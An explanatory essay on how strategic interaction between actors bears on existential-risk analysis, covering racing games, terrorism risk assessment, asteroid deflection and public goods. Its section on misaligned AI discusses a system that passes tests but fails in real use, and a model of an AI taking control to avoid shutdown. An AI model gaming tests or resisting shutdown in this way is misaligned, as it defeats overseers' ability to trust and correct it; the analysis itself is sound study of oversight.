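# When strategic interaction between actors matters for the analysis of existential risk

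## Existential risk and the ways other actors can matter

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers who study such risks can draw on decision theory, which deals with a single decision-maker facing uncertainty, and game theory, which deals with several decision-makers who must each take the others' choices into account. Decision theory suits the risk of a large asteroid impact well enough. A race between states to build a dangerous technology seems to call for game theory, and an analyst who ignores it may well recommend the wrong action. Most cases are less clear, because other people can be relevant to a risk in more than one way.

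The definition above shortens one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which covers threats of "premature extinction" or of the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. Besides extinction, Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, technological maturity reached in a hopelessly flawed form, and ruin that comes after a good start. The word "premature" matters because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe will end humanity in any case, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe. A global catastrophic risk can be less severe than an existential one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) gives the common definition: a threat that could kill at least a tenth of the world's population or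 do comparable social damage.

A government responding to an asteroid that may hit Earth needs to know the probability of impact, the likely damage, and the cost and reliability of each countermeasure. The asteroid will not react to the government's plans, although other governments might when deciding who should deflect it. The analysis is different when two states are developing the same technology, which promises a large military lead to whichever gets it first and carries some chance of destroying both. Each state sets its pace partly in response to the other. An analyst advising one of them would miss this by assigning the rival a fixed probability of finishing first, much as an astronomer assigns one to an impact.

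The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry illustrates the difference with a river and three bridges. The first bridge is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten people who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five who cross the third. An ordinary traveller can rank the bridges by these dangers alone. Now suppose the traveller is a fugitive, and a pursuer with a gun is waiting on the far bank at a bridge of her choosing. She will expect him to take the safe bridge, which gives him a reason to risk the rocks, but she can work that out too, and so on without end. The rocks and cobras are as dangerous as before, but the fugitive cannot rank the bridges without predicting what the pursuer will do, and her choice depends on what she thinks he will do.

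This line differs from the one between natural and human-made risks. Bostrom argues that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred, and that most of the danger now comes from human activity, especially future technology. This makes it more likely that other actors' choices are involved. But a human-made risk can still have only one decision-maker, as with an accident in the only laboratory that works on some pathogen.

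### Three ways in which another actor can matter

An actor here is a state, firm, group or person that chooses with an aim in view. Definitions of strategic interaction between actors vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses a broad one, which requires only that each actor's outcome depend on the others' choices as well as its own. The Encyclopedia's entry on game theory treats the theory as useful only when an actor's best action depends on its expectations about the others. The difference matters for existential risk because one actor can put another in great danger without giving it any reason to act differently. It therefore helps to separate three relations, though this is a working distinction for this analysis and not a standard one in the literature.

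In the first case, the other actor's behaviour only adds to the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each run a programme with an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a global catastrophe. The combined chance is 1.99 per cent a year. If one country stops, the total falls by 0.99 percentage points, compared with 1 point if the other programme had never existed. The other programme therefore roughly doubles the risk but leaves the value of stopping almost unchanged. Unless the first country's decision was already very close, it needs only a forecast of the other's programme, which it can make much as it would forecast volcanic eruptions.

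The second relation is that the other actor's behaviour changes which choice is best. Rasmusen (2005) gives an example in *The Rules of the Game*. A firm is deciding whether to open a dry cleaner's in a town that already has one. If the established firm keeps its prices high, the newcomer can expect to make $82,000, after allowing for a 30 per cent chance of recession. If the established firm starts a price war, the newcomer can expect to lose $118,000. If the newcomer stays out, it makes nothing. Once the newcomer has opened, the established firm would make $82,000 by keeping its prices high and lose $68,000 in a price war. It will therefore keep its prices high, and the newcomer should enter. An analyst who ignored the established firm's interests and treated its two responses as equally likely would calculate an expected loss of $18,000 for the newcomer and advise against entry.

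Entry pays if the chance of high prices is above 59 per cent, so the decision depends on that probability. Once the newcomer can forecast what the established firm will do, it faces an ordinary decision. But to make that forecast it has to work through the firm's own decision, and where that depends on what the firm expects of the newcomer, the two decisions have to be solved together. The newcomer doesn't need to reason this way about the recession, which Rasmusen represents as a move by "Nature", a pseudo-player that acts at random with fixed probabilities. An asteroid is a move by Nature in the same sense.

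In the third relation, by contrast, an actor's own choice changes what the other does. Rasmusen's example is the Rhineland crisis of 1936. France planned not to fight, and Germany remilitarised the territory. On his account, had France planned to fight if and only if Germany moved in, Germany would have stayed out and France would still not have fought. Historians may dispute whether Germany would have stayed out, but the logic is sound. France does not fight in either case, so the difference in Germany's conduct comes from France's plan. A forecast of German conduct made without considering French policy could not have been right under both plans.

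### Payoffs, best responses and five simple games

Game theorists describe what an actor wants with payoffs, which are numbers assigned to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In the simplest games, only the order of the numbers matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is three outcomes scored 3, 2 and 1, which could equally well be scored 7,326, 12.6 and minus 1,000,000. The order is not enough when actors have to weigh probabilities, as they must in a race that may end in catastrophe.

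We also need three terms that Rasmusen defines. A best response is the choice that gives an actor its highest payoff, given what the others do. A dominant choice is the best response to anything the others might do, even something foolish. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices, one for each actor, where no actor would gain by changing only its own choice. If every actor has a dominant choice, those choices form an equilibrium, but many equilibria contain no dominant choices.

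Suppose that two actors each choose between restraint and racing to develop a dangerous technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry uses the conventional letters for the four possible payoffs: R (reward) for each actor if both show restraint, P (punishment) for each if both race, T (temptation) for an actor that races alone, and S (sucker's payoff) for one that shows restraint alone. If T is higher than R, an actor does best to race when its rival shows restraint. If P is higher than S, it does best to race when its rival also races.

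| Game | Order of payoffs | Best response to restraint | Best response to racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | race | race | both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | race | race | both race |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | restrain | race | both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | race | restrain | one races, the other restrains |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P, e.g. R > S > T > P | restrain | restrain | both restrain |

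(Stag Hunt and Chicken each have a further equilibrium in which the actors choose at random with certain probabilities.)

The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. In Rasmusen's version, each serves one year if both stay silent and eight if each blames the other. If only one blames the other, he goes free and the silent one serves ten. Each suspect therefore serves less time by blaming the other, by one year if the other stays silent and by two if the other blames him. So both blame, and they serve sixteen years between them, the worst possible total. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each will wait for the stag if he trusts the other to wait. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. Deadlock and Harmony have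 no comparable stories, probably because they pose no puzzle, since in both games the actors reach a result that neither would trade for the mutual alternative.

The same weapon can give rise to different games, depending on which decision is being analysed. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. If building them costs 1 and lets a sole possessor take 2 from its rival, the decision to build is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A side gets 1 if only it builds (T), 0 if neither does (R), minus 1 if both do (P), and minus 2 if only its rival does (S). If each side can retaliate and a first strike would only weaken the reply, the decision to use them is a Stag Hunt, in which the post puts peace at 0, striking first at minus 2, striking when the other also strikes at minus 4, and holding back under attack at minus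 5.

Observers cannot tell which game actors are in from their actions alone. Two actors that race may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both would be better off if neither raced, a Deadlock, where both are content to race, or a Stag Hunt, where each races only because it expects the other to. This is one reason why writers on artificial intelligence disagree about the race to build AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). Abraham, Kavner and Moon classify the race in the title of their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that it is a "trust dilemma", another name for the Stag Hunt. They start from the assumptions that might lead the United States to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational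 and put survival first. From these they infer that a race would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, so cooperation serves each side better. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that the companies are racing and say so, but holds that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

The dispute between the first two classifications is about whether T is higher than R, that is, whether a state would want to build the technology if it were sure its rival would not. The answer depends partly on how likely the technology is to end in catastrophe.

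### What a dominant choice leaves open

An actor with a dominant choice doesn't need to predict its rival, so by the narrow test of when game theory is useful, the Prisoner's Dilemma hardly needs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the game notes that each side need only know its own payoffs to conclude that it should race. That conclusion holds even if it is wrong about the other's intentions or knows nothing of them. Rasmusen adds that it also holds if one suspect learns the other's move before making his own.

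Dominance reasoning is limited because it compares racing with restraint while holding the rival's choice fixed. Suppose that one state has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma and its rival has those of a Stag Hunt. If they choose at the same time, the first races, and the second, foreseeing this, races too. If the first can instead restrain itself visibly and irrevocably before the second decides, the second will also restrain itself, and the first gets R instead of P. The third relation can therefore make restraint the better move even for an actor that would race against any fixed choice by its rival. This doesn't work in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because the rival will race whatever it sees the first state do.

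The interaction matters a great deal to somebody who wants to change the outcome. The two suspects would both gain from a pact of silence, but neither has a reason to keep a promise that nobody can enforce. A third party could change this by adding a penalty for blaming. With Rasmusen's prison sentences, a penalty of less than one year changes nothing. Between one and two years, silence becomes the best response to silence but not to blame, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt, where a pact can hold if each suspect trusts the other to keep it. Above two years, silence is dominant and the game is Harmony. Whoever sets the penalty needs these figures for both suspects, although neither suspect needed them for his own decision.

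A legislature can impose such a penalty on firms, but no one can do the same to states. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) starts from the fact that states recognise no central authority and so cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. The parties to a treaty have to build the penalty, or a means of checking on one another, into the treaty themselves, and they will do so only if both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a Deadlock they do not, so negotiation would be pointless. A legislature that faced two firms in a Deadlock might still want to restrain them, to protect everyone else whom the catastrophe would reach.

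## Risks from chance and risks from adversaries

The fugitive at the river faced rocks and cobras, which kill at fixed rates, and a pursuer who was trying to predict his route. Governments also face both kinds of danger and often have to pay for protection against both from one budget. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how a defender should divide limited resources among several sites. The defender should concentrate them on the sites where they do the most good if chance decides where disaster strikes, but spread them to reduce the loss at the most vulnerable site if an adversary decides.

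Suppose that a disaster would cause a loss of 100 at one site or 90 at another. The defender has ten units of defence, and each unit cuts the loss by 4 at the first site or by 3 at the second. If disaster is equally likely to strike either site, a unit reduces the expected loss by 2 at the first and 1.5 at the second, so the defender should put all ten in the first. The losses are then 60 and 90, for an expected loss of 75. An attacker who sees this allocation will strike the second site and cause a loss of 90. Against such an attacker, the defender can do better by putting about 5.7 units in the first site and 4.3 in the second, which makes the loss about 77 at either. Any other division leaves one site with a larger loss, and the attacker will choose that site.

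Dividing the resources evenly raises the expected loss only from 75 to 77 if there is no attacker. If there is one, the expected loss is 90 when the defender concentrates its resources and 77 when it divides them evenly. A defender who is unsure should therefore spread its resources unless it puts the chance of an attacker below one in seven. Concentrating also depends heavily on the forecast. If the probability that disaster strikes the first site falls from 50 to 42 per cent, all ten units should move to the second.

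Whether the attacker can see the defences makes no difference in this example. An attacker who cannot see them does best to choose at random, striking the first site three times in seven, and the average loss is then 77 however the defender divides its units. A defender who divided the units in proportion to the possible losses would put 5.3 in the first site and 4.7 in the second, and the attacker could cause a loss of 79. Golany and colleagues found that proportional division, which is common in practice, is not the best policy against either kind of risk. Their results assume that each unit of defence does as much good as the last. If later units do less good, a defender facing only chance will often spread its resources too.

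### The dispute over probabilities of attack

In 2004 the US government ordered regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security based them mainly on probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. The usual formula for terrorism risk multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and the loss if it succeeds. A committee of the National Research Council objected in 2008 that terrorists observe defences and choose their attacks accordingly. It wanted analysts to derive the probability of an attack from a model of the terrorists' decisions instead of asking experts to estimate it.

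Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the department's approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They treat probability as a degree of belief, so analysts can assign one to a terrorist's choice as well as to an equipment failure. They also argue that numbers prevent misunderstandings. In 1951 American intelligence reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had understood the odds to be much lower, and Kent's own colleagues had meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent. To account for terrorists who adapt, Ezell and colleagues say analysts should start from existing defences and reassess the probabilities when those defences change. They concede that it is almost impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their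 plans because of it.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an estimate can change the behaviour it describes. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. A terrorist who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The terrorist chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Another terrorist, with no idea which attack would work, might pick whichever the experts think most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be right only because the terrorist followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

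Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, a terrorist group can carry out only one of two attacks. Both sides believe at first that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B a 60 per cent chance. Success would kill a million people. The defender can cut this to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. If the group must act on what it knows now, it will choose B, so the defender should prepare for B alone. But if the group can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40 per cent chance that it learns B would fail and tries A instead. In that case, preparing for B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, while preparing for both saves 576,000. The defender's estimates are accurate either way, but the group may know more than the defender by the time it acts.

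Brown and Cox add that better information could make attackers less of a threat, because they would call off attacks they knew would fail. Their own numbers give little support to this. If a group can investigate both plans, it attacks only 72 per cent of the time, but it always succeeds when it does. If it can investigate neither, it always attacks and succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

Records of past attacks can also mislead defenders about which defences to strengthen. Brown and Cox imagine a case in which 46 per cent of type A attacks succeeded and only 11 per cent of type B, which seems to call for stronger defences against type A. But elite attackers nearly always used type A, and ordinary attackers mostly used type B. Within each group, type B succeeded about twice as often, at 91 per cent against 50 for the elite and 10 per cent against 5 for the rest. Stronger defences against type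 A would push both groups towards the method that works better for them.

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they lack, and that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. They are right about the logic, because Ezell and colleagues had written that there is "no fundamental difference" between estimating probabilities for terrorists and for natural or engineered systems, and the toy examples show that there is one. But the figures in the examples are invented, so they don't show how often the error is large. Brown and Cox also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research as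 evidence that experts predict political and military events slightly worse than random guesses would. That would also count against game-theoretic models, since somebody has to estimate what the attacker wants.

Reassessing after each new defence can also leave the defender moving resources back and forth, as in the two-site example. The defender puts everything into the first site, learns that an attacker would now strike the second, and moves everything there. The attacker then prefers the first site, so the defender moves everything back, and never reaches the division that holds the loss to 77. To find that division, the defender has to work out what the attacker would do under each possible division before choosing one. Ezell and colleagues do list this as an approach, using a decision tree in which the attacker's choice is a chance event whose probability depends on the defender's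 decision. Adversarial risk analysis does the same, and obtains the probabilities by modelling the opponent's decision. Analysts can therefore use probabilities of attack, provided they estimate a separate one for each defence under consideration.

### Defending against chance and attack together

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, put both kinds of threat into one model. The defender divides its spending between protection from natural disasters and from terrorism, and an attacker who sees this division decides how much effort to make. More defence can discourage the attacker by making an attack less rewarding, but it can also lead the attacker to try harder to make up for the lower chance of success.

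In one of their examples, the chance of damage is a / [10(a + d + 1)], where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's spending on protection from terrorism. Suppose that damage is worth 500 to the attacker and each unit of effort costs it 1. With no defence, the attacker makes about 6.1 units of effort and has an 8.6 per cent chance of success. If the defender spends 11.5 and the attacker's effort stays the same, the chance falls to 3.3 per cent. But the attacker does best by roughly doubling its effort to 12.5, which leaves the chance at 5 per cent. Spending beyond 11.5 reduces the attacker's effort, and the attacker gives up when spending reaches 49. More spending always lowers the chance of damage in this example until the attacker gives up, but an analyst who treated the attacker's effort as fixed would overstate the benefit of the first 11.5 units by nearly half.

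Attackers with many targets can also shift their effort to the less protected ones. Zhuang and Bier conclude that strengthening many individual targets is a poor defence against terrorism, and that protection from natural disasters becomes relatively more worthwhile. They suggest that the Department of Homeland Security may have overemphasised terrorism. Their argument does not apply to intelligence work or border security, which protect many targets at once.

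The same reasoning applies to engineered pandemics. A stockpile of vaccine against one pathogen is less useful against an attacker, who can choose a different pathogen, than against a natural outbreak. Masks and ventilation that work against any airborne pathogen leave the attacker fewer options, though the attacker could still choose one that spreads another way. If every successful attack would end in extinction, the attacker's options differ only in their chances of success, and the defender should work on the one most likely to succeed.

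Zhuang and Bier assume that both sides know each other's aims and that the attacker responds sensibly to what it sees. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, asked what a defender should do if the attacker might not respond at all. They used estimates of the property losses terrorism could cause in 47 American urban areas, ranging from $413 million in New York to $200,000 in Fresno. They set the defender's budget at $675 million, the total of federal grants to these areas in 2004.

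In one version, a non-strategic attacker always strikes either New York or Chicago, with equal probability, however well defended they are. A defender certain of facing this attacker spends the whole budget on those two cities and cuts the expected loss to $7.5 million. That leaves San Francisco unprotected, and a strategic attacker would cause a loss of $57 million there. A defender certain of facing a strategic attacker spreads the money over six cities and holds the loss to about $21 million, whichever kind of attacker appears. Wrongly assuming a strategic attacker therefore costs about $13 million, and wrongly assuming a non-strategic one costs about $36 million. The defender does better to plan for a strategic attacker unless the attacker is more than 73 per cent likely to be non-strategic.

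That was the lowest threshold in Shan and Zhuang's twelve main illustrations. It stayed above 58 per cent when they varied the budget, although they acknowledge it can fall below 50 per cent in extreme cases. Their defender also knows exactly which cities a non-strategic attacker would favour and agrees with a strategic attacker about what each city is worth, whereas real defenders seldom know either attacker's preferences this precisely.

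### Sorting existential risks by source

Existential risks come mainly from natural hazards, accidents, deliberate attacks and the by-products of competition. Natural hazards and most accidents don't react to defences, although the people who might cause accidents can become careless if they feel safe. Attackers do react to defences, by looking for gaps in them. Competitors don't intend harm, but each one's willingness to risk it may depend on what its rivals are doing.

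Bostrom offers a different classification, of the ways technology could devastate civilisation, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, so his subject is wider than existential risk. A type 1 vulnerability exists when destruction is so easy that a few malicious people can cause it, for example if anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home. In type 2a, a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so, for example states that would be safer if they struck first. In type 2b, many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the total is devastating, as in a more severe form of global warming. Type 0 covers technologies with a hidden danger, whose first users cause a disaster by mistake. Physicists had to check for such a danger before the first atomic test, by working out whether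 the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

| Source of risk | Example | What may respond to a defence | Nearest of Bostrom's types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazard | asteroid impact | nothing | none |
| Accident | experiment with an unknown danger | usually nothing | type 0 |
| Deliberate attack | engineered pandemic, nuclear first strike | the attacker | type 1 or type 2a |
| By-product of competition | climate change, hurried development of AI | the competitors | type 2b, in part |

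Bostrom's types are more useful for choosing remedies than a classification by source. He proposes stronger preventive policing against type 1 and stronger global governance against type 2. Classifying by source puts both a lone terrorist and a frightened government under deliberate attack. But a government that would strike first only because it fears being struck may hold back if its own weapons could survive an attack. This kind of deterrence would do little to stop someone who wants to destroy civilisation regardless of the consequences.

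Type 1 also involves less strategic interaction than it seems to. Suppose that a million people could build such a weapon and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in a given year. An analyst can expect about ten attacks a year without modelling anyone's reasoning, much as an insurer forecasts fires. Predicting the targets may still require strategic analysis, because attackers can take defences into account when choosing them.

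For a small country whose emissions hardly affect the climate, continuing to emit may be the best choice whatever other countries do, so there is less reason to model its decision as a game. A race between two AI developers does not fit neatly into Bostrom's type 2a or type 2b, because it involves few actors, as in type 2a, but none of them intends the harm, as in type 2b. Each developer may slow down or speed up in response to the other, so there is a stronger case for modelling the race as a game.

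### Asteroid deflection and laboratory leaks

Defending against asteroids could introduce an adversary into what otherwise seems the clearest example of a risk from chance. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection* (1994) that a technology that can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could also push a harmless one onto such a course.

Suppose a natural impact large enough to threaten civilisation happens once in 500,000 years on average. A defence that prevented all such impacts would still make the world less safe if people used it to cause them more often than that. Astronomers can estimate the natural rate from craters and the orbits of known asteroids, but there is no comparable record of misuse, which depends on what future states and groups will want.

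Misuse seems unlikely for three reasons. A state with nuclear weapons can already destroy targets faster and more accurately. Redirecting an asteroid to hit Earth would probably take years, during which other states might notice and push the asteroid back. A large impact would also harm the attacker. That harm would not deter a group that wanted everyone dead, but such a group would need a space programme. Still, the natural risk is only two in a million a year, so even a very small chance of misuse matters.

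Sagan and Ostro thought it premature to develop the technology before a threatening asteroid had been found. Searching first makes sense on these figures, because if a survey finds nothing dangerous for the next century, a deflection system kept ready during that time would protect against little but could still be misused. Deciding whether to keep a system permanently ready requires a judgement about other actors, whereas choosing how to deflect an asteroid already known to be on a collision course is mostly a problem of engineering and chance.

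Whether strategic interaction matters to the risk of a leak from a biological weapons laboratory also depends on the decision being made. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. An engineer who wants to prevent another such leak can use ordinary probabilistic risk assessment, with failure rates for filters, seals and staff, because none of these changes in response to the assessment. A government deciding whether to have a weapons programme at all must consider whether its rivals will start programmes in response, each with its own chance of a leak.

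An accident can have strategic consequences. If a pathogen leaks from a laboratory, a neighbouring state may mistake the outbreak for an attack and retaliate. Analysts can estimate the probability of the leak from the failure rate of the laboratory's filter, but their estimate of the damage has to include what that state would believe and do.

### A misaligned AI as a hazard or a player

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its designers did not intend. Overseers could treat a misaligned system as a hazard with a failure rate. If it does something dangerous in one test out of a thousand, they would expect about the same rate in use and put most of their safeguards where a failure would do the most harm. This is reasonable as long as the system's failures don't depend on what it expects the overseers to do.

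But a system might be able to tell tests from real use, and its aims might give it a reason to pass the tests. It could then have a perfect record in testing and fail often afterwards. The record would be misleading in the same way as the attack statistics in Brown and Cox's example, which were accurate but reflected choices that the attackers would change. Such a system is itself a player, since it makes choices to achieve an aim and those choices depend on what it expects others to do. This implies nothing about whether it is conscious.

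*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a preprint by Saklakov (2026), models the problem from the AI's side. The AI receives a reward r in each period that it runs, and values a reward in the next period at γ times the same reward now. While people control it, they shut it down with probability p in each period. It can instead take control, with a one-time loss C, and then run for ever. Complying is worth r / [1 − γ(1 − p)], and taking control is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C. If γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, complying is worth about 50r and taking control 99r − C, so the AI gains by taking control if C is less than about 49r. If γ is only 0.9, complying is worth 9.2r and taking control at most 9r, so the AI complies even if C is zero.

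In this calculation the AI is the only decision-maker, and the chance that people shut it down is fixed, like the chance of falling rocks for the fugitive. Saklakov then adds an overseer who responds to the AI. If each side knows the other's incentives and the AI would lose nothing by taking control, the model has no stable peaceful outcome, and either the AI acts first or the overseer shuts it down. If the AI would lose by taking control, peace is possible.

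The formulas also imply that some precautions can backfire. Suppose that γ is still 0.99 and that taking control is worth 59r after subtracting its cost of 40r. When the chance of shutdown is 0.1 per cent a period, complying is worth 91r, so the AI complies. If nervous overseers raise the chance to 1 per cent, complying is worth only 50r and the AI does better by taking control. Overseers who thought of the AI as a hazard would not expect this, because shutting down a hazard more often can only reduce exposure to it.

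Saklakov's model assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds. If half of all attempts failed and failure meant immediate shutdown, taking control would be worth at most 49.5r, slightly less than the 50.25r from complying when p is 1 per cent. The AI would then comply even if the attempt cost nothing, so the overseers' ability to detect and stop an attempt can matter as much as the AI's aims. The model also defines an aligned AI as one for which the cost of taking control is practically infinite, so its finding that aligned systems comply follows from that definition. Because p is fixed, the model also can't represent overseers who shut the system down only when it misbehaves. Such overseers would give the AI a reason to behave well whenever it thinks they might notice.

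Overseers will often be unsure whether a system is a hazard or a player. Shan and Zhuang's comparison suggests planning for a player if a neglected gap could be disastrous and the extra precautions are cheap. The shutdown example complicates this, because a precaution that provokes a player may do harm that far outweighs the money spent on it. Checking a random sample of the system's real work avoids some of the difficulty, because it gives an unbiased estimate of a hazard's failure rate and a player cannot tell in advance which tasks will go unchecked.

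## Prevention as a shared task

A country that prevents a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction protects everybody, including people whose governments paid nothing, whereas a city that strengthens its defences against terrorists protects mainly its own residents. Economists call protection that reaches everybody a public good. *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside 2009), a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book of the same name, gives the usual definition: one person's use of the good leaves just as much for others, and typically nobody can keep others from using it. The classic example is a lighthouse, which guides shipowners equally well whether or not they helped pay for it. Each owner therefore has a reason to free-ride, which means using the light while letting others pay for it.

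The Global Priorities Institute regards protection from catastrophes as a public good shared across generations as well as countries, and expects markets and governments to supply far too little of it. People not yet born would benefit, but they can't contribute. The size of the shortfall depends on how countries' efforts combine, and sometimes one country has enough at stake to fund protection for everyone.

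### How efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules, under which the smallest or the largest contribution determines how much everyone gets. If three countries contribute 2, 3 and 7 units of protection, everyone gets 12 units when contributions add up, 2 when only the smallest counts and 7 when only the largest does. One more unit from the country that contributes 3 would raise the sum to 13 but wouldn't change the smallest or the largest contribution.

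All three rules apply to large risks. One successful mission to deflect an asteroid protects every country, and a second is useful only as a backup. Greenhouse gas emissions add up, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest effort, so smallpox threatened every country until health workers had ended the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977. Barrett compared asteroids, polio and climate change in a 2007 Carnegie Council talk, *Why Cooperate?*. His book *Why cooperate?* has chapters on single best efforts, weakest links, aggregate efforts and mutual restraint, which means agreements about what states should not do.

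Restraint resembles disease eradication if a single release of an engineered pathogen would be enough for a catastrophe, since everyone's safety then depends on the least careful actor. The remedies differ, though. A country that fails to vaccinate its people may lack money or clinics, which other countries can supply, but a state that refuses to give up a weapons programme usually does so because it wants the weapons.

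When protection depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, each country bears the whole cost of its contribution but gets only part of the benefit. If a tonne of emissions does $100 of damage worldwide and 1 per cent of that falls on one country, the country gains from avoiding that tonne only if doing so costs it less than $1. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that does less than the others reduces its own protection along with theirs, and one that does more wastes the extra effort. Each country therefore wants to match the others, as in the Stag Hunt. Under the best-shot rule, a country gains nothing from building its own system once another has built a better one.

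Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, accordingly predicted the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Their experiments, in which players contributed in turn, strongly confirmed these predictions.

Less free-riding doesn't guarantee more protection, however. If 200 countries each have a 99 per cent chance of doing their part in an eradication campaign, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is only 13 per cent. If ten countries each have a 50 per cent chance of building a working asteroid defence, again independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 per cent. Voluntary action can therefore be more likely to succeed at a task that invites free-riding but needs only one success than at a task with better incentives that fails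 if any country fails.

One risk can also involve more than one rule. In a pandemic, the best vaccine design can serve every country, doses from different factories add up, and the least careful laboratory may determine whether an outbreak occurs. An analyst therefore has to ask how efforts combine for each measure, not just for the risk as a whole.

### When one country would pay alone

US government agencies estimate what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If people would each pay $1,000 to reduce that risk by one in 10,000, 10,000 of them would together pay $10 million to save an average of one life. Agencies call this amount the value of a statistical life and use it to decide which safety measures are worth their cost.

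Suppose a $10 billion programme would reduce the risk of human extinction by one in 10,000. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth $330 billion to a country of 330 million people, which should pay for it even if nobody else contributes. A country of 3.3 million should not pay for it alone, because the programme is worth only $3.3 billion to that country. The break-even population is 10 million, and dozens of countries have more people than that. But poorer people can afford to pay less for safety. At $1 million a life, a country would need more than 100 million people to gain from paying alone.

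Two countries of 330 million people would each prefer the other to pay, since free-riding saves $10 billion. But each would lose far more if neither paid, so the game is much like Chicken. If they choose at the same time without consulting each other, and any country that pays must spend the full $10 billion, there is an equilibrium in which each pays with a probability of 97 per cent. The chance that neither pays is then about 1 in 1,100. With ten such countries, each pays with a probability of 32 per cent, and the chance that nobody does rises to 2 per cent. Adding countries makes prevention less likely in this equilibrium because each relies on the others. Real governments can talk and can see whether anyone has started, so a more likely result is delay while they argue over who should pay.

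Shulman and Thornley make a similar calculation for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, looking at catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of at least 17 per cent over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

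Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. If each life is valued at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of this would go to Americans already alive, so the package would be worth its cost even if the government ignored foreigners and later generations.

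The assumed reduction of 0.1 points is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that match what we know of our own, and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the estimate more than it supports it. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of measures against nuclear war. On their cautious figures, though, the package breaks even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, a reduction of 0.025 points is enough. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic.

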